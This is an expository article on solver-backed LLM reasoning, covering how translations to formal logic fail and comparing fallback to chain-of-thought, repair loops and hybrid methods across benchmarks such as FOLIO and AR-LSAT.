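# Fallback to free-form reasoning when symbolic solvers or parsers fail

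## How solver-backed reasoning works and how it fails

Solver-backed reasoning answers logic and mathematics problems in two steps. A large language model first rewrites the problem from ordinary language into formulas or code, which is called translation or autoformalization. A solver, a program that derives answers from formulas by fixed rules, then computes the result. The usual alternative is chain-of-thought, in which the language model writes out its reasoning step by step in ordinary language before it answers, and nothing outside the model checks the steps.

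Language models read ordinary prose well but can make mistakes in long deductions. Solvers avoid these mistakes, but they accept only input in an exact formal grammar. Two systems from 2023 are the usual reference points: *LOGIC-LM*, which Pan, Albalak and colleagues tested on five logic benchmarks, and *SATLM*, which Ye, Chen and colleagues tested on eight datasets, including arithmetic word problems. Both need a translation that the solver can run, and the language model does not always produce one. Designers must decide what the system should do when this happens, and the answer depends partly on what went wrong.

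### The three stages

The prompt gives the language model a few worked examples, often with a description of the formal grammar, and the model then translates the new problem. A rule that a bulb glows when its circuit is complete might become `Complete(circuit) ∧ Has(circuit, bulb) → Glowing(bulb)`, where ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "implies". Predicates such as Complete and Has stand for properties and relations. Logic-LM's prompts put formulas beside the sentences they express. SatLM keeps the sentences as comments in Python-like code, which Ye and colleagues found made the translations more faithful.

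Next, the solver searches for values that satisfy the constraints. In a small example from the SatLM paper, the constraints are x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and the query is x − 2. The solver finds x = 2 and y = 1, and substituting x = 2 into the query gives the answer, 0.

Multiple-choice questions need more work at this last stage. For law-school logic questions, Logic-LM has the solver try to prove each option separately. For ordering puzzles, the solver lists every arrangement that fits the constraints, and hand-written rules check whether an option matches an arrangement on the list.

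The solver's guarantee is exact, but it covers only the translated problem. Let Φ be the facts that a problem states and Q its question, and let Φ̂ and Q̂ be the language model's translations of them. SatLM counts an answer *a* as correct when Φ̂ ⊨ (Q̂ = *a*), meaning that every assignment of values that satisfies the translated facts also gives the translated question the value *a*. The original Φ and Q do not appear in this condition, so an answer can satisfy it even when the translation is wrong. Both 2023 papers acknowledge this limit, and Pan and colleagues call the reasoning faithful only assuming that the problem formulation is correct.

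If the translated facts contradict each other, no assignment satisfies them and the condition holds for every *a*, because contradictory premises entail everything in classical logic. A system therefore has to check that the translated facts are consistent before it trusts a proof from them.

### Solvers and benchmarks

Three solvers recur in this literature. Z3, from Microsoft, checks whether some assignment of values makes a set of formulas true, and it handles integers, real numbers, lists and strings as well as true-or-false variables. Prover9 works on first-order logic, the standard logic of predicates with "for all" and "there exists". It puts the formulas into a normal form and applies resolution, a rule that combines two clauses by cancelling a statement in one against its negation in the other. Pyke is a simpler engine for facts and if-then rules that reasons forward from the facts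 or backward from the goal. Logic-LM picks a solver to suit each benchmark and uses a fourth tool, the package python-constraint, for ordering puzzles, while SatLM uses Z3 for everything.

Seven benchmarks matter for what follows:

- **FOLIO.** Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FOLIO*, collected 1,430 expert-written conclusions, each of which is true, false or unknown given one of 487 sets of premises.
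- **AR-LSAT.** Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *AR-LSAT*, gathered 2,046 five-option questions from the US Law School Admission Test of 1991 to 2016, about ordering, grouping or assigning people under rules.
- **ProofWriter.** *ProofWriter* (2020) uses facts and rules in simple English that a program generated from synthetic logic programs; the answer is true or false, with "unknown" as a third option in one version.
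- **PrOntoQA.** These are synthetic true-or-false questions, many about invented creatures such as "jompuses", and repeated use of one inference rule (from A and "if A then B", conclude B) solves them all.
- **LogicalDeduction.** Part of the BigBench collection, it asks for the order of three, five or seven objects given a few clues.
- **GSM8K.** This is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, which the SatLM paper calls GSM.
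- **CLUTRR.** Each problem tells a short family story and asks how two of its characters are related.

### Failures that leave a trace

The simplest failure is a translation that the solver cannot run. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the errors that cause this in first-order logic. A formula may contain a variable not bound by "for all" or "there exists", a stray parenthesis, or a raw figure such as "42.3 billion". A predicate may also take two arguments in one formula, as in Sees(Tiger, Mouse), and one in the next, as in Sees(Mouse), which makes Prover9 stop with an error about multiple arities.

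How often this happens now depends heavily on the model. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports that qwen3-coder-next made 1,257 execution errors on the satbench benchmark, while gpt-oss-120b made three errors in total, none of them in execution. The target language also matters because each output format has its own typical errors.

A timeout occurs when the program is well formed but the solver does not finish within its time limit. Timeouts are a minor problem on the benchmarks above. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave each Z3 program for AR-LSAT 30 seconds, and with GPT-4o only one program in 4,600 timed out. SatLM labels both timeouts and syntax errors as ERROR.

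Two further failures appear only after the solver has run. The formulas may contradict each other, so that no solution exists. SatLM labels this UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable", and it occurred in 15.5% of the system's CLUTRR problems. The formulas may also allow several solutions that give different answers, which SatLM labels AMBIG. In one example, three numbers sum to 500, the first is 200, and the second is twice the third. The language model defined a total as the sum of the three numbers but never wrote that the total is 500. Any value of the third number then satisfies the formulas, although the problem has a single answer, 100.

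Ni and colleagues describe the same pair as failed checks of existence and uniqueness. Both checks assume that the problem has exactly one right answer, which is reasonable for exam questions but less so for everyday ones. They also help only if the system runs them. The Logic-LM paper includes a golf puzzle in which Dan finished second and above Eve. GPT-4 numbered the places so that a higher finish had a lower number, but it wrote Dan > Eve. Because of this error, three finishing orders fit the constraints instead of one. A uniqueness check would have caught the error, but Logic-LM only looked for an answer option among the listed orders, and it gave a wrong answer.

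### The dog problem

A GSM8K problem from the SatLM paper shows how a contradiction arises. A dog's tail is half as long as its body, its head is a sixth as long as its body, and the dog is 30 inches long overall. How long is the tail?

The language model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, wrote formulas equivalent to these, with L for the whole length, t for the tail and h for the head:

```
L = 30
L = t + h
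t = L / 2
h = L / 6
```

The four lines mistakenly apply the fractions to the whole dog instead of its body and leave the body out of the sum. The third and fourth lines give t = 15 and h = 5, so the second line makes the dog 20 inches long, while the first makes it 30. No values satisfy all four lines, so the solver reports UNSAT.

The correct translation needs a variable b for the body. The tail is b/2 and the head is b/6, so

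b + b/2 + b/6 = 30.

The left side is 5b/3, which gives b = 18. The tail is 9 inches and the head is 3, and 18 + 9 + 3 = 30 as required.

Now suppose the model had made only the first mistake. The following variant is an invented illustration, not an output from SatLM:

```
L = 30
L = b + t + h
t = L / 2
h = L / 6
```

These formulas are consistent and have exactly one solution, t = 15, h = 5 and b = 10, so the solver returns 15 for the tail without any warning. That answer is wrong by six inches. The variant is a better translation than the original because it has one mistake instead of two, but the original's second mistake exposed the first.

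A Python interpreter would not have caught even the original version. In Python, "=" stores a value rather than asserting an equation, so a program that sets L to 30, computes t = 15 and h = 5 from it, and then sets L to t + h overwrites 30 with 20 and raises no error. The interpreter also doesn't track the range of possible solutions, so it can't detect that there is more than one. This is the main practical difference between a solver and the systems, common since 2022, in which a language model writes an ordinary program and Python executes it.

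| Failure | Can a Python interpreter detect it? | Can a solver detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax or execution error | Yes | Yes |
| Timeout | Yes, with a time limit | Yes, with a time limit |
| Contradictory formulas (UNSAT) | No | Yes |
| Several solutions (AMBIG) | No | Yes, if the system tests for a second answer |
| Silent mistranslation | No | No |

### Silent mistranslation

The last row covers translations that run without error and pass any checks the system makes, but misstate the problem. The SatLM paper includes real cases. In one CLUTRR story, Jason is the father of Donald and of Russell's father. The model recorded him as the father of Donald and Russell, which makes Russell his son instead of his grandson. In a GSM8K problem, a man rings a small bell "4 times more than 1/3 as often" as a big one, for 52 rings in all. The intended reading adds 4 to a third of the big bell's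 rings, which gives 36 rings of the big bell. The model multiplied the third by 4 instead, and its formulas give about 22.3.

The number of times a bell rings must be whole, so 22.3 cannot be right. If the translation had also required whole numbers, the same mistake would have produced a contradiction and the solver would have reported it. Whether a failure is silent or visible therefore depends on how much the translation states and how much the system checks. Thatikonda and colleagues write that standard parsers and provers cannot automatically detect errors of meaning. That is true of a single wrong formula taken alone, but some of these errors can be detected when the formulas are combined, as the dog problem shows.

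*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists the usual formalization errors: the wrong connective ("and" for "if–then"), an added or missing "not", "some" for "all", and a reversed implication. In problems with many statements, errors also include invented and omitted facts. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found invented axioms, including assumptions about harm with no basis in the source text.

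Mistranslation happens partly because ordinary language leaves a lot unsaid. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) attributes it to unstated rules that readers supply from common sense, and to sentences with complexly nested clauses. Even FOLIO's human annotators had to go back and add such unstated premises, for example that "located in" is transitive. Mistranslation can also be the dominant failure. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), a manual audit of 750 infeasible solutions from generated solver programs traced all of them to mistranslation.

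### How to measure success and failure

Fallback means answering by chain-of-thought because the solver route returned no usable answer. Four quantities describe a system that uses it. For N problems, let e be 1 when the solver can run the translation, f be 1 when the final answer comes from fallback, and c be 1 when the answer is correct; each is 0 otherwise. Then, summing over the problems:

- **Execution rate** = Σe / N, the share of problems whose translation the solver can run.
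- **Execution accuracy** = Σec / Σe, the share of correct answers among problems whose translation ran.
- **Fallback rate** = Σf / N, the share of problems whose final answer comes from fallback.
- **Fallback accuracy** = Σfc / Σf, the share of fallback answers that are correct.

If every translation that runs yields an answer and every other problem goes to fallback, then

overall accuracy = (execution rate × execution accuracy) + (fallback rate × fallback accuracy).

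Without fallback, the second term is zero. In Logic-LM (2023), the solver could run 32.6% of GPT-4's translations of AR-LSAT problems, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. The solver alone therefore solved 19.6% of the benchmark. On PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction, which use simpler language, every translation ran.

The execution accuracy figures count right answers, not right translations, and on a benchmark with two options a bad translation will often give the right answer by luck. Researchers also define successful execution differently. Pan and colleagues require that the formulas contain no grammar errors. When Ni and colleagues turn on their existence and uniqueness checks, a program must also produce exactly one answer to count. These checks lower the execution rate and raise the execution accuracy without changing the translations.

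### Three responses to a failure

When the solver route returns nothing usable, a system can try to repair the translation. This is usually done through self-refinement, which sends the solver's error message back to the language model so that it can correct the formulas. A system can also fall back to chain-of-thought, as Logic-LM does when its formulas contain grammar errors, or abstain by returning no answer, which benchmarks usually score as wrong. SatLM abstains after a single pass, although later writing often groups it with Logic-LM. Its paper describes no fallback to chain-of-thought and mentions re-prompting only as future work.

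Designers can combine these policies. Ni and colleagues allow up to two rounds of repair, then report results separately for abstention and for fallback. All three policies need a sign that something went wrong, and a silent mistranslation like the 15-inch tail produces none.

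## The case for falling back to chain-of-thought

When the solver cannot run a translation, the language model that wrote the broken formulas can still reason about the original problem in prose. Falling back to that reasoning lets the system return an answer, which is usually what the user wants.

Whether it should stop depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Score a correct answer as 1, no answer as 0 and a wrong answer as −*c*. If chain-of-thought is right with probability *p* on the problems where the solver route failed, answering is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. That is better than silence when

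*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, fallback needs to be right more than 80% of the time. Any chance of a right answer justifies fallback if wrong answers are harmless. Benchmarks usually score a wrong answer the same as a missing one, which sets *c* to zero and makes even a random guess better than abstaining. Some evaluations explicitly use guessing as a fallback. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) tests language models that write a formal plan for a tool to execute. If the tool cannot parse the plan, the evaluation picks a random answer for multiple-choice questions and marks other questions wrong.

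A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence for fallback, since guessing also raises the score. The better argument is about *p*. Formalizing a problem and reasoning through it in prose are different tasks, so a model can fail at one and succeed at the other. If this is common, chain-of-thought will often succeed where translation failed. If translation fails mainly on problems too hard for the model anyway, fallback is closer to guessing.

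### Logic-LM's rule

Logic-LM has the simplest version of the policy. With its optional self-refinement step included, the procedure is:

```
Input: problem P, question G, repair limit R

F ← the language model's translation of P and G
r ← the solver's output on F
repeat up to R times, while r is an error:
    F ← the language model's correction of F, given r
    r ← the solver's output on F
if r is not an error:
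    return the answer option that matches r
otherwise:
    return the language model's chain-of-thought answer to P and G
```

In their main results, Pan and colleagues set R to zero, so a single grammar error sent a problem to chain-of-thought. The last line starts again from the original wording and ignores F, so if one of ten formulas has a stray parenthesis, the nine correct ones are discarded too. The rule also never falls back once the formulas run, which is why the golf puzzle with Dan and Eve got through.

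The released code has a setting for handling failed executions, and chain-of-thought is only one of the options. SourcePulse's *Logic-LLM*, a summary of the code repository, lists two backups, a random guess and an answer from a language model. When Canoğlu and Qara (2026) reran the code on recent models in *Prove What You Can*, they enabled the chain-of-thought backup, turned self-refinement off, and called this the strongest configuration. A language-model backup can also reuse answers saved from an earlier chain-of-thought run. This should barely affect accuracy here, because Pan and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where saved and fresh answers will rarely differ.

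Whether a system guesses or reasons when the solver can't run affects its accuracy, and the published numbers show that Pan and colleagues used reasoning. With GPT-4 on AR-LSAT in 2023, the solver alone contributed 19.6 percentage points. Random guesses on the 67.4% of problems without a runnable translation would have added about 13.5 points, for a total near 33%. The reported accuracy is 43.0%, which is far too high for guessing.

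With weaker models, chain-of-thought may be no better than guessing. In the same tests, ChatGPT scored 17.3% on AR-LSAT with chain-of-thought, below the 20% that guessing would give on average, while GPT-4 scored 35.1%. The case for fallback was therefore much weaker for some models than for others, and it should get stronger as models get better at reasoning in prose.

### How far the errors overlap

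*LINC* (Olausson, Gu et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence that the solver route and chain-of-thought fail on different problems. In LINC, a language model translates a problem into first-order logic, and Prover9 then decides whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. LINC takes a majority vote over ten translations and has no fallback, so its errors all come from the solver route. On 182 FOLIO problems, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain-of-thought, which also used a majority vote over ten samples. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.58).

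Olausson and colleagues then read the mistakes. LINC's came from translation, in three forms:

- **Unstated facts.** One problem has the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and adds that Harry read "Walden". GPT-4's formulas never state that Harry is a person, so Prover9 cannot apply the rule and returns "uncertain".
- **Symbols that hide information.** GPT-4 turned "Nazi German politician" into the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician. Nothing connects that predicate to German, so Prover9 could not conclude that the man was German.
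- **Syntax errors.** These occurred in 13% of GPT-4's translations, and multiple arities were the most common kind.

Chain-of-thought had three failure modes of its own:

- **A verdict that contradicts the reasoning.** Asked whether platypuses are reptiles, GPT-4 found no evidence either way in the premises and then answered "false" instead of "uncertain".
- **Invalid deductions.** Students with an F1 visa must apply for one of two permits if they want to work. Mike must apply for one of those permits, so GPT-4 concluded that he has an F1 visa, although nothing rules out the other visa in the problem.
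- **Long paths it did not find.** In one problem every person either studies or teaches, no young person teaches, anyone who studies is a student, and all students are humans. Rose is young or a student. It follows that Rose is human, because if she is young she does not teach, so she studies and is a student. GPT-4 reached the case where Rose is young and gave up.

LINC also answered "uncertain" more often than chain-of-thought did, on 57% of the problems against 41%. Translation tends to lose information and seldom adds any, so the prover often lacks a premise it needs. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, against 81% for chain-of-thought, but it found only 60% of the true and false cases, against 75%.

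The published counts yield this table for the 182 problems:

| | Chain-of-thought right | Chain-of-thought wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **LINC right** | 108 | 24 |
| **LINC wrong** | 29 | 21 |

Chain-of-thought was right on 29 of the 50 problems that LINC got wrong, or 58%. That is below its overall accuracy of 75%, but far better than guessing among three labels. Olausson and colleagues attributed 16 of the 21 errors the methods shared to ambiguous or faulty problems, which leaves five sound problems that both got wrong. Always choosing the correct method when either was right would have solved 161 of the 182 problems, or 88.5%.

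Pairing free-form prompting with more free-form prompting would bring less variety in errors than pairing it with LINC. Olausson and colleagues measured how often two methods gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the problems where at least one of them was wrong. The share was between 0.52 and 0.56 for pairs of methods in which GPT-4 did the reasoning itself, and between 0.14 and 0.22 when LINC was paired with any of those methods.

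These results make a good case for combining the routes, though the small overlap in their errors is still larger than chance predicts. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, about 12 problems would fall in both (50 × 45 / 182), but 21 do. Removing the 16 faulty problems brings the overlap down to roughly the chance level, but Olausson and colleagues checked only the shared errors for such faults, so some of the other 53 errors may have the same cause. The routes look roughly independent on sound problems, so neither does better than usual on the problems the other gets wrong.

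The larger limitation is that fallback runs only when the solver returns an error. Voting over ten translations had already reduced errors to 2% of LINC's predictions, which is three or four problems. On two of the five sound problems that both LINC and chain-of-thought missed, none of the ten translations ran, so fallback would have returned a wrong answer. Adding Logic-LM's fallback rule to LINC could therefore have rescued at most two problems, about one percentage point. Nearly all of the 29 problems where chain-of-thought would have helped were mistranslations that ran without an error, and the solver probably returned "uncertain" for most of them. A system needs a better trigger than a syntax error to benefit from chain-of-thought on such problems.

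### Newer triggers

Two systems from 2026 still switch to ordinary reasoning for a whole problem, but they changed the condition for doing so.

In *eMoT* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the language model Qwen-32B answers every problem twice, once by reasoning in prose and once by writing a Python program that computes the answer. If the program crashes, the model rewrites it, and if it still fails, the prose answer is used. In the paper's example, a problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white, the program refers to a variable it never defined. Falling back takes no extra time because the prose answer already exists, but producing both answers takes extra computation on every problem.

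The other trigger in eMoT is disagreement between the program's answer and the prose answer, in which case the language model sees both and picks one. This comparison can reveal a problem that the Python interpreter would not report. In one test problem, 20 chickens each eat three cups of feed a day, and their owner has already given them 6,887,508 cups. The program returned −6,887,448 cups for the last meal, and the prose answer was 0. The model chose the program's answer, which the benchmark counts as correct even though a meal cannot contain a negative amount of feed.

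On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K that includes extreme numbers, eMoT scored 71.5%, compared with 69.4% without the adjudication step and 65.6% without the Python route. The check can miss errors in the problem summary that the language model writes first. Both routes start from that summary, so an error in it can lead them to the same wrong answer.

*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that tolerates some malformed formulas, so it falls back less often. A filter replaces each malformed formula it finds with the constant "true", which adds no information. If the filter replaces more than one fact, or the query itself, the system answers by chain-of-thought. Otherwise Z3 runs on the remaining formulas. Unlike Logic-LM, the system can still use the valid formulas when one is malformed, but it reasons without the premise that was replaced.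 If that premise mattered, the answer may be a confident "unknown".

Contradictions do not trigger fallback in this system either. Each fact φ gets a weight

*w*(φ) = exp(−*H*(φ)),

where *H* is the average uncertainty of the language model over the tokens it wrote for that fact. When the facts contradict each other, the system keeps the consistent subset with the largest total weight. When several answers fit, it looks for one extra fact that would settle the matter and asks the language model whether the problem or common sense supports it.

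The dog problem shows the danger of discarding facts to restore consistency. Its four faulty formulas were L = 30, L = t + h, t = L/2 and h = L/6. Dropping any one makes the rest consistent, but the tail then comes out at 15, 0 or 25 inches, depending on the formula dropped, instead of the correct 9. Each choice replaces a failure the solver had reported with a wrong answer and no warning. A system that falls back to chain-of-thought when the formulas contradict each other would at least return to the original wording.

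The tolerant approach still did well on benchmark averages. With GPT-5.4, Wang and colleagues report 78.1% accuracy on 200 FOLIO problems, against 76.4% for Logic-LM and 74.5% for chain-of-thought. On ProofWriter the figures were 98.6%, 95.0% and 87.1%. The filter matters a great deal for weaker models. Removing it from the version that uses Qwen2.5-7B lowered accuracy on FOLIO from 64.5% to 48.0%. The filter both neutralizes bad formulas and triggers fallback, and this test does not separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues also found that, with the same model, fallback answers were right less often than solver answers on all four benchmarks.

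### Checking one step at a time

Both of these systems still hand a whole problem to one route or the other in the end. Hybrid Reasoning, the method in *Prove What You Can*, divides the work more finely and reverses Logic-LM's order. The language model answers first, and the prover takes over where the model is undecided. It works in three stages:

1. The language model writes a proof tree, which is a list of intermediate claims. Each claim cites the premises or earlier claims that support it. The model also gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain.
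2. The system translates each claim and its cited supports into first-order logic, separately from the rest of the problem, and Prover9 checks whether the claim follows. The system discards any claim that fails. A failed check does not count against the verdict, because the translation may be at fault.
3. If the verdict is true or false, the system returns it unchanged. If it is uncertain, Prover9 tries to prove the conclusion, and then its negation, from the premises together with the claims that passed. If either proof succeeds the verdict changes, and otherwise it stays uncertain.

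In an invented run on the problem about Rose, the model uses its understanding of English to claim first that Rose does not teach if she is young, and then that she studies if she is young, but it stops there and answers "uncertain". Prover9 confirms both claims, provided that the translation treats Rose as a person. In the last stage, Prover9 adds the claims to the premises, finds the remaining steps from studying to being a student to being human, and changes the verdict to "true".

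The system uses ordinary chain-of-thought only as a last resort, when the model produces a malformed proof tree and then fails to correct it. This happened in 2 of 4,085 runs.

Canoğlu and Qara tested the method with five models, among them GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They used the same 182 FOLIO problems as Olausson and colleagues. They also used 210 problems from the hard part of ProverQA, a benchmark with language written by a model and labels validated by a prover, where each problem needs six to nine steps. The table gives mean accuracy over the five models, in percent:

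| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reasoning | 88.4 | 78.8 | 96.8 |
| The model's verdict before repair | 82.4 | 65.0 | 87.4 |
| Logic-LM with chain-of-thought fallback | 83.1 | 73.9 | 81.6 |
| Whole-problem translation with Prover9 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 97.2 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 64.8 | 96.4 |
| Chain-of-thought | 80.9 | 65.0 | 87.0 |

Hybrid Reasoning leads on the two harder benchmarks. Averaged over models, it beats Logic-LM by 5.3 points on FOLIO (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 8.5) and 4.9 points on ProverQA (2.4 to 7.3). Among the results for single models, only GPT-5 Nano's gain over Logic-LM on FOLIO remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The FOLIO score may also be close to the highest the benchmark allows, since Olausson and colleagues found many of its problems faulty.

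The table also shows that plain fallback, using Logic-LM's 2023 rule with current models, comes second on both hard benchmarks and beats chain-of-thought alone by almost nine points on ProverQA. But it does worse than chain-of-thought alone on ProofWriter, most likely because some translations ran but gave wrong answers.

Most of Hybrid Reasoning's gain comes from the last stage. Across four benchmarks, including PrOntoQA, which was too easy to matter, Prover9 changed 378 "uncertain" verdicts. It corrected 326 wrong answers, made 19 right answers wrong, and replaced 33 wrong answers with other wrong ones. Fifteen of the 19 harmful changes were on ProverQA. Of the 52 changes that ended in a wrong answer, 41 came from contradictory translated premises, for example when an exclusive "either ... or" was translated as an inclusive one. A consistency check before the proof should catch many of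 these contradictions.

When Canoğlu and Qara let unchecked claims into the last stage, harmful changes rose from 19 to 89, mostly with one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When they let Prover9 overrule "true" and "false" verdicts as well, it overturned only 10 to 15 of 2,500 and did slightly more harm than good. On problems with a definite answer, the models gave the opposite label at most 3.1% of the time but answered "uncertain" on 19% to 47%, depending on the benchmark. Repair from the premises alone, without any of the model's claims, recovered most of the gain. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from a second attempt by a different method, which is also the argument for falling back to chain-of-thought, except that here the solver backs up the model.

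Before any solver runs, a system can also translate only the passages that the language model is confident about and leave the uncertain ones in ordinary language. This avoids forcing a vague sentence into a formula that distorts it. However, a solver cannot use the untranslated passages, so any step that depends on them rests on the language model's judgment. Hybrid Reasoning instead tries to translate every claim and discards what fails, and its last stage consists entirely of formulas.

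FregeLogic consults the Z3 solver only when the model votes are close. Like Hybrid Reasoning, it uses the solver only when the models are unsure, so neither system can correct a mistake that the models make with confidence. Judging by Canoğlu and Qara's error counts, this limitation seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on their benchmarks. It would reduce accuracy more with models that are often unanimous and wrong.

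### The lost guarantee

People add a solver to get answers that provably follow from the stated facts. The main objection to all of these designs is that a chain-of-thought answer has no such proof, so a system that falls back loses the property it was built to provide.

When a problem's translation fails to run, the solver cannot produce a proof, so the choice is between an unchecked answer and none. Using chain-of-thought for that problem does not affect the proofs of problems the solver did answer.

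This reply is less convincing for a system as a whole. When Logic-LM was run with GPT-4 on AR-LSAT in 2023, about two thirds of its answers came from chain-of-thought, so "solver-backed" was a poor description of the typical answer. Hybrid Reasoning relies on the language model even more. Prover9 supplied the final verdict in 6.9% of its FOLIO runs and 19.4% of its ProverQA runs. Every other "true" or "false" came from the language model, even where the prover had confirmed some of the steps. Canoğlu and Qara accept this and recommend whole-problem translation to users who need a certificate and their own method to users who need accuracy.

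The prover's certificate covers only the translated problem, so a proved conclusion can still be wrong for the original. In Canoğlu and Qara's tests on ProverQA, a formal proof was a weaker sign of a correct answer than the unaided verdict of the model that wrote the formulas. With whole-problem translation, conclusions that Prover9 proved true were correct 82.0% of the time, while the models' own "true" verdicts, before any repair, were correct 88.9% of the time. The prover did find more of the true cases, 66.6% against 55.1%. On FOLIO, an easier benchmark, its "true" verdicts were slightly more reliable than the models', at 90.7% against 88.3%.

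These numbers weaken the objection considerably for people who only want the most probable answer, but less for those who have to justify the answer to others. They can read and correct a flawed translation line by line, and the solver will then give a result that follows from the corrected version. A fallback answer comes with only a prose argument, and a reader has to check every step by hand.

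## The case for repairing or resampling the translation first

When a translation will not run, the same model may do better on another attempt. If a later attempt works, the answer still comes from the solver. On this view, a system should try again before falling back to chain-of-thought or abstaining.

Some translation failures are chance errors, which a retry can fix, and others are mistakes that the model makes every time it sees the problem. In the 2023 tests of LINC, GPT-4's attempts had an average 13% risk of a syntax error. If every attempt had carried that same risk independently, all ten attempts would fail on about one problem in 700 million. The actual figure was about 2% of problems. In the two cases that Olausson and colleagues describe, all ten translations contained the same kind of mistake, a predicate with inconsistent numbers of arguments.

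Let *s* be the chance that one attempt at a particular problem gives a correct translation. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts does is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s* = 0.4, five attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success, but with *s* = 0.02 the chance is less than 10%. Better feedback or an easier formal language can raise *s*, while sampling helps by making the attempts less alike. A system that makes several attempts also needs a way to choose the correct one.

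### Logic-LM's repair loop

Logic-LM's self-refinement prompt contains the faulty formulas, the solver's error message and a set of worked examples that show common mistakes and their remedies.

Pan and colleagues reported these figures in 2023, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Execution rate, before | Execution rate, after | Execution accuracy, before | Execution accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
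| GPT-4, FOLIO | 79.9 | 85.8 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4, AR-LSAT | 32.6 | 39.8 | 60.0 | 58.8 |
| GPT-3.5, FOLIO | 66.7 | 84.3 | 61.8 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3.5, AR-LSAT | 11.3 | 21.8 | 57.7 | 60.3 |

GPT-4's execution accuracy drops slightly after repair because repaired formulas gave the right answer less often than formulas that ran the first time. Repair did not damage good formulas, since the loop never touches formulas that already run. Multiplying the two rates before and after repair shows that about 73% of GPT-4's repaired translations gave the right answer on FOLIO and about 53% on AR-LSAT, though these samples are small, at roughly 12 and 17 problems.

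For comparison, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought scored 70.6% on all of FOLIO and 35.1% on AR-LSAT. Repair therefore looks about as good as fallback on FOLIO and better on AR-LSAT, though nobody compared the two on the same failed problems.

Repair made about 17 more AR-LSAT problems runnable, but about eight of them then produced wrong answers, which the system cannot detect as it can a failure to run. Under the scoring rule used earlier for fallback, giving an answer that is right 53% of the time is better than giving none only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.1 times the reward for a right one. On FOLIO the limit is about 2.7 times.

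Further rounds added little. On FOLIO the execution rate kept rising over three rounds of repair, but accuracy levelled off.

### What the error message leaves out

A solver's error message names a rule of grammar that the formulas break. It carries no information about the problem, so any edit that satisfies the rule will do. One LINC translation of "the security deposit can be either equal to one month's rent or more" contained

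`Deposit(x) = y | Deposit(x) > y`

where the vertical bar means "or". Prover9 rejects this because its grammar has no ">" sign. A model could fix the error by defining a new predicate for "more than", which keeps the meaning. It could also delete everything after the bar. Prover9 would accept that just as readily, but the formula would then require the deposit to equal the rent exactly.

Repair works better when the feedback is more informative. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tests this on 500 translations that its checker had rejected, with up to three attempts at each. Telling the model only to try again produced an acceptable translation in 4.8% of cases, and adding a short diagnosis of the fault raised this to 22.8%. Showing the model complete formulas for readings that the checker accepts raised it to 62.6%, but the model is then largely copying an answer, and most systems have no such formulas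 to show it.

The 4.8% also provides a baseline, which many studies of repair lack. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) warns that a repaired answer may succeed only because of the extra attempt, not the feedback. Its review of earlier work finds that self-repair brings modest and uneven gains once researchers account for the extra computation. Logic-LM's figures don't control for the extra attempt, so part of the improvement may come from that attempt alone.

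Concrete counterexamples can also serve as feedback. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), a model had four turns at each of 30 tasks with hidden checks. It solved 27 when it saw cases that its last attempt got wrong, 7 when it saw only error messages, and 8 when the prompt just asked it to correct itself. Error messages were therefore no better than a general request. The loop with counterexamples also recorded 99 breakages against 311 fixes, so about a quarter of its changes made things worse.

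Detailed feedback does not always fix errors of meaning. *FormalRx* (2026) describes a loop that reports the type of error, its location and a corrected statement. On a sample of 100 problems, the system wrote eight candidates per problem in each round. The number of problems with at least one candidate that compiled but misstated the problem fell only from 47 in the first round to 43 in the third. These counts overstate the failures, because some of those problems also had correct candidates.

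### Checking whether a repair is an improvement

*Logic-LM++* (Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna, 2024) changes Logic-LM's repair loop in two ways. It replaces the worked examples in the repair prompt, which seemed to distract the model, with the text of the problem and its question. It also has the language model compare the old and new formulas against the problem, and goes back to the old version if the new one is not closer in meaning.

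The comparison addresses repairs that fix a formula's syntax but change its meaning. In one FOLIO problem, GPT-4 fixed a syntax error but also changed "no young person teaches" to "all young people teach". Logic-LM accepted the new version because it ran, while Logic-LM++ rejected it.

With GPT-4 on FOLIO, execution accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 79.9% under Logic-LM's own refinement, and the execution rate was about one point higher. The solver alone gave the right answer on 74.4% of problems, up from 68.6%. Most of the benefit came in the second round.

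Kirtania and colleagues report that Logic-LM++ raised execution accuracy with GPT-4 on AR-LSAT from 60.0% to 66.2%, while the execution rate stayed near 32%. This gain is less convincing than it appears because the starting figures match Logic-LM's results before any repair. After repair, Logic-LM could run 39.8% of the translations, and its solver was right on 23.4% of the benchmark, against 21.2% for Logic-LM++. The stricter loop in Logic-LM++ therefore gave fewer wrong answers than Logic-LM with repair, but also slightly fewer right ones.

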